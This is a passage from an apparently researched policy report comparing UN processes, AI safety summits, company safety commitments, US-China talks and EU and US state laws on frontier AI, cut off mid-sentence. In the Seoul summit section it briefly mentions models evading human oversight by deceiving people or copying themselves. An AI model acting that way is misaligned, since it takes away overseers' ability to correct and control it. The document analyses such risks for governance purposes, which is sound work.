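When governments speak of development in AI negotiations, they often mean capacity-building, which leads to different rules from the rights-based and safety-based framings. For the hiring system, a drafter with this framing asks whether the applicant's country has a regulator who can examine the software and a judge who can understand the evidence. For the pathogen model, she asks whether a government outside the United States and China could test the model or would have to trust the developer. Her rule would provide money, training and computing power, and might put no duty on the developer.

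Bąk and colleagues argue that this work is the foundation of safety, not an alternative to it, because a right or a safeguard means little where nobody can enforce it. The Panel's evidence partly supports them. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. A network of competent testers in many countries would help catch such failures.

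But capacity-building also includes spreading access to capable models. The Dialogue's mandate covers the development of open-source AI, which lets poorer countries adapt a model and keep their data at home. However, the open release of a dangerous model cannot be undone. Funding testing and incident response clearly helps with catastrophic risk, while funding only access could increase it. Where texts promise "capacity" without saying which kind, donors choose what to fund.

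Developing countries also have reason to doubt that the money will come. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, used its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) to ask for financing and measurable progress on promises governments had already made. Bąk and colleagues, writing about Asia and the Pacific, concede that the region has made little progress on discussing catastrophic risk while its policymakers struggle to keep up with foreign technology. If wealthy governments want support for rules on frontier models, they will probably have to pay for some of this capacity first.

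### The Security Council briefing

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. On 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of national leaders, it heard from the heads of two frontier developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that they told the Council AI could be a risk to all. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, described AI as "everywhere" that week.

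The Council is the only UN body that could turn such a warning into a duty on every state, and the limit on military AI in Resolution 79/325 does not apply to the Council. But a briefing creates no obligation. At a Council debate a year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had rejected centralised international control of AI. As long as Washington keeps that position, it can veto any binding resolution on frontier models. The briefing was valuable mostly because it presented the danger, in the developers' own words, to the governments that could act on it.

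### Common understandings before the 2027 review

The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its task is harder than the first Dialogue's because Resolution 79/325 requires the co-chairs to hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, where the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

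Common understandings would not bind anyone, but they would be the first text on AI priorities that governments negotiate through the Dialogue. The co-chairs alone were responsible for the Geneva summary. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the co-chairs use the Panel's work to structure the consultations. This would at least make it awkward to omit frontier risk again, particularly as the Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

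The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published in January, made a more ambitious proposal for a global framework for evaluating frontier models, alongside measures on access and capacity. Governments could begin with a smaller agreement, for instance that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before using a model internally as well as before releasing it, and that someone other than the developer should see the results. The co-chairs could build on Resolution 78/265, which already encourages testing before deployment.

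Other subjects will compete for space in the text. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups ask for the second Dialogue to prioritize AI's environmental footprint, and the Group of 77 will want firm language on capacity. If governments insist on unanimity, as they often do at the UN, a single delegation could weaken any sentence about frontier models.

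### The six questions

1. Whom does it bind? No UN text on AI imposes safety duties on a developer. UNESCO's members have procedural duties to submit and report, and Resolution 79/325 governs the UN's own bodies.
2. What triggers the duty? UNESCO's Recommendation and the 2024 resolutions cover AI in general, without a threshold for dangerous models. The Panel can issue a brief when a new danger appears, but this does not oblige anyone to respond.
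3. At which stage does it apply? UNESCO's text covers the whole life of a system, and Resolution 78/265 encourages testing before deployment. The Panel can study unreleased models only through what developers or researchers disclose.
4. What must the duty-holder do? Governments should assess risks, protect rights and help one another build capacity. The Panel must report each year, and the second Dialogue's co-chairs must seek common understandings.
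5. Who checks, and with what consequence? UNESCO collects reports from governments, and the Assembly hears from the Panel. Nobody inspects a developer, and there is no penalty.
6. What or whom does it leave out? The Panel and the Dialogue leave out military AI. The United States remains a UN member but voted against the Panel's appointment, and it is leaving UNESCO.

### What universal membership gains and costs

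The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Their people could still die in an epidemic started with the help of a frontier model. At the UN, their governments can question the countries where developers work and rely on an assessment that scientists from their own regions helped write. No other venue offers this to so many governments. A rule that originated at the UN would also be harder to portray as a way for rich countries to protect their companies.

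The UN process is slow, and its agreements are imprecise. Governments promised the Panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, and on their own schedule they will have agreed only on priority areas by September 2027. Each round of negotiation favours subjects that nearly everyone supports, such as protecting children, over those that would constrain a few powerful companies and their governments.

The Assembly usually acts unanimously, but it can legally act by majority, as it did when it appointed the Panel over American opposition. A majority could also adopt a clear statement on frontier models. The statement would carry the authority of most of the world's governments, but American developers would have to follow it only if the United States made it law.

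## AI safety summits and arrangements led by the United States and China

The United States and China have both signed texts on frontier models at gatherings smaller than the UN. Governments held four AI summits between 2023 and early 2026. No organisation runs the series. Each host chooses the theme, draws up the guest list and leads the drafting, so a host can add a new danger to the agenda within months, and the next host can drop it just as quickly. Both countries have also formed groupings of their own, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a direct dialogue.

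### Four declarations

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable general-purpose models, and were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that do not follow human intent. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies that build such models. The declaration also covers human rights, fairness and privacy, but mainly as concerns about AI in general.

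South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "inter-related goals". A separate statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU described capabilities that could make a frontier model's risk severe, such as helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The pathogen model would fit the first example. The ministers intended to work on shared risk thresholds before the next summit. China took part in their meeting but did not sign the statement.

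In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such differences by scoring 15 AI instruments and institutions on the principles they emphasise. Their index adds the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts those for rights and safety. Bletchley scores −1.0 and Seoul −0.5. On a separate scale for closing the gap between rich and poor countries, Bletchley scores 0 and Seoul 1. A half-point rise on a hand-coded index is slight evidence of a shift, but the next two summits moved much further in the same direction.

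France and India chaired the third summit, which France called the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt mostly with access, jobs, energy use and the public interest. They wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They did not agree on the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

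The United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. A single redraft would have struggled to satisfy both governments, since Britain wanted a more demanding text on security and the United States objected to the prospect of regulation itself.

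At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration whose guiding principle is "welfare for all, happiness of all". Security and trust is one of its seven themes, and others include skills, science and access to computing power. The United States probably rejoined the signatories because the declaration relies on voluntary cooperation and so requires little of them. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

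Support for the summit declarations roughly tripled in a little over two years, while their content on frontier models shrank. The larger number of supporters may be part of the reason, because most countries have no frontier developer and many attended to gain access to the technology. But the host countries and the American government also changed, so the larger membership doesn't explain all of the reduction.

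Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. As host, it will have more influence over the agenda than any other government, and it could return to the thresholds left unfinished since Seoul. Its drafters could start from the ministers' descriptions of severe risk, which many governments have already accepted.

### The Seoul commitments and who kept them

Companies made the most specific promises in the summit series. In Seoul, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Four more joined later.

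Each company promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit, and explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in the process.

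The developer of the pathogen model would have to decide in advance how much help to an amateur is too much, test for it, and hold the model back if its safeguards failed. This is close to the safety-based rule in the first section, and it covers development as well as release. The weakness is that the developer chooses the threshold and can make it vague. A company that sets it at "significantly increases the chance of mass death" could later dispute whether an increase is significant.

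METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) that 12 companies had published frameworks, or 60% of the 20 signatories. These 12 account for more than 60% of frontier development because they include the largest American developers. Mistral AI and Zhipu were among the signatories not counted, and some of those may have published frameworks since.

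Publishing a framework meets only one of the promises. There is a fair count of the companies that did so, but no reliable count of those that kept all the commitments, because the other promises depend on what a company did with each model and the commitments provide for no inspector. In August 2025, for example, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing safety information at the same time. Google replied that it was honouring them. Both sides could claim to be right because the text sets no deadline for publishing information about an individual model.

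### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts write it, advised by a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the UN's scientific panel, the report summarises research and does not recommend policies.

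The first full report covered bias and privacy as well as weapons and loss of control. The second focused on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capability, so it is more useful for a safety rule and less useful to a rights body. It found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The pathogen model is therefore an extreme version of a case companies have already had to consider.

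The United States supported the first full report but not the second. American experts still took part, and the findings do not depend on a government's approval. But a summit host can't assume that the US government will accept those findings as common ground.

### Government testers and their network

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. These institutes employ technical staff who can test models, so governments can learn some things about a model that its developer doesn't publish. In November 2024, an international network of these institutes and equivalent offices launched in San Francisco, with initial members from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

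The network has run joint tests mainly to find out whether different testers get comparable results. In the first exercise, members ran the same kinds of test on one of Meta's Llama models and learned that small differences in method could change the score. The second exercise tested two models in ten languages. In the third, members tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. None of the exercises was used to approve a model for release. The work is slow but necessary, because two governments can't share a threshold if their tests give different results for the same model.

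The institutes' names and remits then moved away from "safety". In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would still examine a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but a biased hiring system is now outside its main work. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assesses foreign models, and is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In December 2025 the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

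The American centre has continued testing under its new name, and signed three of its five agreements with developers in May 2026. But Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether its evaluations will connect to the pre-release access that developers may give the government under the June 2026 executive order. Participants at the July meeting they summarise generally wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes, and more data on how models behave in real use.

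China is not in the network, although it has institutions that could join. One of them, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, helped lead the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) with a researcher from Cambridge. The report describes the network and its joint tests as an American contribution, and calls for a global framework centred on the UN. In July 2026 another Chinese institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and benchmarks. Without coordination between the two efforts, American and Chinese testers could reach different conclusions about the same model and have no agreed way to resolve the disagreement.

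### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, along with a 13-point action plan. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Asia Times (2026) reports 28 partner nations, mostly from the global South, which matches the total if China is the twenty-ninth signatory.

The proposed design lets any sovereign state join, with no test of its political values. Guey and colleagues contrast this with the Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe's convention, which tie cooperation to human rights and democracy. On their index, the new organisation scores +2.0 and the convention −1.5. Among the 15 cases, only China's own 2023 initiative combines universal membership with such a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development, and that initiative is a declaration without an organisation.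 The UN is equally open, but its texts place more emphasis on human rights.

The comparison has limits. Four of its five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored the organisation from its founders' statements of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had signed. They gave it 1 out of 5 for formal structure because it had no public charter, secretariat, budget or voting rules. The July agreement changes part of that assessment, but whether members get more than a meeting in Shanghai will depend on who funds the organisation and who makes its decisions.

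The index also places rights and safety at the same end of the scale. A treaty against discrimination and a declaration about biological weapons can therefore get similar scores, although governments may accept one and refuse the other. China's record suggests that it treats rights and safety differently. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its action plan includes "safety and controllability" among its six principles, but the proposed organisation has no human rights condition for entry. China might be willing to discuss a rule about dangerous capabilities but not one about political surveillance.

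So far China has offered mostly cooperation and access. Tanner and colleagues report that its planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, one of which is security governance. Members could use the organisation to learn how to test the models they import, or only to obtain the models.

### Pax Silica

The United States has responded to dependence on China by organizing a supply chain with partners. Under the non-binding Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025, partners cooperate on the "strategic stacks" of technology, from minerals and semiconductors to AI. Ten more partners joined at the June 2026 summit, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, presumably to avoid diplomatic problems over its status.

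A small amount of funding has followed. Tanner and colleagues describe an American call for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The projects would build a platform that verifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speeds them through customs. They would start with a trial in Panama's ports.

Pax Silica places no safety duty on developers, so its members could all comply fully while one of their companies released the pathogen model. Applying a rule triggered by computing power requires some way to know who has the chips, and Pax Silica's shipping records might later help by providing a trusted record of their origin and movement. However, the State Department designed the platform to move goods faster, and its partners would have to agree to any such use.

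### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. President Trump's administration revived the idea of such talks in the summer of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked with Chinese officials on an incident channel the weekend before President Xi Jinping's state visit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider economic and trade consultations that weekend as candid and constructive.

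The two governments published their results separately. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI as its seventh item. Under that item, the two countries agree to set up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November 2026, and to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

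*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's sentences beside China's, and the two versions are almost identical. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI", and expected the exchange "by" November. It also claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's list does not use it. The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference has little practical effect. Read literally, however, the term could suggest that the channel is only for systems far beyond today's, and a later agreement would need one definition.

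All the more specific details come from statements by leaders and officials in November. Before leaving for Asia, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same account of his plans for testing and the channel.

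Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run paper, Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

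Bessent also announced an understanding on military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says it covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, found no mention of the understanding in any written statement after the talks. Xi's reported words are compatible with it but too general to confirm it. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House said in writing that Biden and Xi had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

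| Subject | Written passages on AI, September 2026 | What officials or leaders said, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Bessent: it should also prevent misunderstandings |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | Bessent: each side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents |
| Testing before release | Not mentioned | Bessent: an exchange of best practices is expected |
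| Human control | Not mentioned | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
| Military decisions | Not mentioned | Bessent: humans must be involved |
| Common limits on AI | Not mentioned | Trump: "joint guardrails", without details |

### Making the incident channel useful

Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The World Internet Conference cites OECD data in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% concerned digital security and robustness, rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. Most of the incidents would not justify a call between two governments, so the channel needs a threshold. The channel could cover cases such as an AI agent entering critical infrastructure in the other country or the theft of a model that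 can help make a pathogen.

A government also cannot report an accident that a developer hides from it, so the channel's value depends on whether domestic law makes companies report promptly. Even a government that knows about an accident has a reason to withhold a warning, because it may reveal a new capability or a weakness to its main rival. Cold War hotlines faced a similar problem, but a missile launch is much easier to recognise than an AI agent whose owner may be unknown.

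Testing is a more promising subject for a first written agreement. The two sides could compare how they test whether models can help with biological weapons, without sharing the models or their dangerous answers. They could then agree which results should delay a release. Agreeing on this is harder, because Bessent believes the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to keep their technological lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

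Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Officials could use the dialogue to work through such scenarios, which would require no treaty and would quickly show whether both sides mean the same thing by "incident".

### The six questions

| Question | Summit declarations | Seoul company commitments | US–China dialogue and channel |
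|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody in law; governments make political promises | Nobody in law; 20 companies made promises | No developer; two governments stated an intention |
| What triggers the duty? | Frontier capability at Bletchley; AI more generally in Paris and New Delhi | A severe risk that crosses the company's own threshold | An "AI incident", which neither side has defined publicly |
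| At which stage does it apply? | Bletchley and Seoul cover development and deployment | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | After an incident; talks on testing before release are only expected |
| What must the duty-holder do? | Cooperate, share evidence and support testing | Publish a framework, test, reduce risk and stop if necessary | Talk, and set up a channel for communication |
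| Who checks, and with what consequence? | Nobody; later hosts can drop a subject | Outsiders can read the frameworks; no penalty | Nobody outside the two governments; no penalty |
| What or whom does it leave out? | States that decline to sign; enforceable thresholds | Companies that did not sign, and eight signatories without a framework on METR's count | All other governments, and any stated duty on companies |

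### American opposition to international rules

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. He also said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that need careful management. The next day, he promised guardrails with Xi.

The two positions can be reconciled. Trump, Vance and Kratsios have all objected to outside limits on American companies, but a bilateral arrangement with China gives no third country a vote, creates no international regulator and lets the United States withdraw. It can also restrain China, the one rival that Trump fears would benefit from American restraint. His government may therefore accept a limit agreed with China that it would refuse from the UN, though it has not yet published any such limit.

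An agreement between only the United States and China has an advantage for catastrophic risk, because the two governments have authority over most of the relevant companies and computing power and would need to persuade only each other. But a private agreement could protect their lead as well as public safety, for example by restricting the models that other countries may obtain while leaving their own internal deployment alone. The excluded countries could not read the terms and would have no meeting at which to object. If the two governments agree on tests before release, publishing the thresholds would let other governments ask developers to meet them, and would give the Geneva summit something more definite to endorse than guardrails.

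## National and EU laws that bind frontier developers

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that put safety duties directly on frontier developers, which none of the international texts has done so far. Few companies build frontier models and all of them want to sell in large markets, so a law in one place can change how a developer treats a model that people use everywhere.

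A developer that wants European customers must follow European law for the model it offers them. It could run a weaker safety process elsewhere, but it would save little, because it usually sells the same model in many countries and its tests for weapons knowledge apply wherever that model is sold. Better protection against theft also benefits users everywhere. When a company publishes a safety framework to satisfy California, a regulator in Nairobi can read it too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the Brussels effect, because the EU has often had it.

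Some duties do not spread in this way. For example, a regulator's order to withdraw a model applies only within its jurisdiction. A developer can also delay a release in a strict market or skip that market, though this would cost it far more in the EU than in Illinois. California has additional leverage over the industry because several leading developers are based there.

### What the EU counts as a systemic risk

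The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, which it sorts by use, and another for general-purpose models. The strictest rules for models apply to those with systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), such a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for example through the companies that build products on a model.

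The pathogen model clearly fits this definition. One employer's program for ranking applicants falls outside it because the program is not a general-purpose model. If thousands of recruitment tools ran on the same general-purpose model, and it marked women down in all of them, the harm would affect fundamental rights and spread at scale. But it is debatable whether that harm is specific to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker models discriminate too.

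The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's wording as of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a model can receive this classification. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it under the Act.

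Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs) to train it. The developer can contest this presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it would have to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

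### Working out the compute threshold

A common estimate of training compute multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. The 6 is there because, for each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the text and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For a model with 100 billion parameters:

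- 15 trillion tokens give 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU threshold.
- 20 trillion tokens give 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20% above it.

The presumption would begin to apply at about 16.7 trillion tokens. It depends on cumulative training, so later training counts too. If the developer of the smaller model then used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its own attempts, the total would reach 1.05 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. The formula is approximate. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the estimate should include only those active parameters.

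California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times as high, at 10^26. The model trained on 20 trillion tokens reaches 12% of that. A 500-billion-parameter model would reach it after training on just over 33 trillion tokens.

Compute is a useful trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check that estimate against the chips used. But a better algorithm can produce the same dangerous ability with less compute. A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers (distillation) and get much of the larger model's skill. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention distillation.

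The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. The European Commission must change the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, though the July 2026 text still has the original figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The California legislature also acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

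If a developer trained the pathogen model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the European Commission could still designate it as posing a systemic risk, but none of the three state laws would apply to it.

### The duties in Article 55 and the exemptions

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an unofficial copy of the provision, contains four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm.
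2. Assess and reduce possible systemic risks, including risks from the model's development and use.
3. Track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

For the pathogen model, testers would have to try to extract a working method, and the developer would have to reduce the risks they found and protect the weights from theft. The developer would also have to meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as documenting training and test results. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts many open-source models from that documentation, but not those with systemic risk, so a developer cannot avoid the strictest duties by letting the public download a dangerous model.

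The exemption for research is more of a problem, though it does not leave the most advanced models unregulated until release. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their developer places them on the market. But a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and by the time the model reaches the market, the provider must also have dealt with risks from its development.

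These rules do not clearly cover internal deployment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that runs part of a chatbot service for European customers would arguably qualify. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal uses, which does not cover models with systemic risk. However, that exception comes from Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty by itself. A Californian company that used a frontier model only for research in its own offices could still argue that it had not placed the model on the European market.

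The Act also excludes AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sold the same model to both armies and the public would still have to comply with the Act for the public version.

### The Code of Practice and its two lists

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how soon "without undue delay" is. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

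The safety chapter has ten commitments, most of them in the order a company would handle a risk. The developer first writes a framework that describes its process and the levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, analyses them with evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced them. It sends the AI Office a report on each model. It should also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

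These commitments resemble the promises companies made in Seoul, but a regulator now oversees them. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. A signatory has two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

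The drafters disagreed with civil society groups and some members of the European Parliament over which risks every signatory must assess. The first draft put large-scale discrimination on the same list as weapons and loss of control. By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list contained four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Risks to fundamental rights had moved to a second list, which companies only had to consider. The objecting members of Parliament, who had helped negotiate the Act, protested that the change made assessing these risks voluntary.

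The final Code keeps the four compulsory risks but gives the second list somewhat more weight. A signatory must consider broader categories of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and determine whether its model poses any other systemic risk. If it finds none, it has nothing further to assess from the second list.

Both sides could cite the Act's definition of systemic risk. The critics could point out that it explicitly mentions fundamental rights. The drafters' supporters could answer that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that biased hiring does not require a frontier model. The European Commission summarises systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, which favours the narrower reading but does not settle the matter.

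For catastrophic risk, the Code's four-item list is an advantage because no signatory can leave out the risk that its model helps someone make a pathogen. A different part of the Act was supposed to protect job applicants rejected by AI systems. It treats AI recruitment systems as high-risk and places duties on the companies that make and use them, but those duties have been postponed by 16 months, to December 2027. Until then, the Code's second list is one of the few parts of the Act's framework under which anyone would examine large-scale discrimination by a general-purpose model, and each signatory decides how seriously to take that list.

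### What the Commission has been able to do since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code by the end of that year, and that its AI Office had been discussing compliance with them. The Commission says it still prefers to start with these discussions, but if they fail, it can now demand information, inspect a model, require safeguards, impose fines, or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

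Suppose the AI Office suspects that the developer of the pathogen model is about to release it in Europe with weak safeguards. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, including every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators tried.

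The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must first consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or with any other provider, in at least the past 12 months. The check is sensible because many qualified testers have worked for the companies they would examine, though such contracts do not automatically disqualify them.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the provider appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. California's SB 53 gives no regulator a comparable power. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so for the Commission to use this power in time, the AI Office has to learn of the danger early enough. Its best sources are the developer's own notification and model report.

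Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently commits an infringement, such as refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

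### Three American states with one template

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. The three laws share most of their definitions and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a developer can prepare for all of them with much the same paperwork.

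This template defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's definition excludes companies that only use or build on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

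The definition of catastrophic risk is much more precise than the EU's definition of systemic risk. The developer's activities must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

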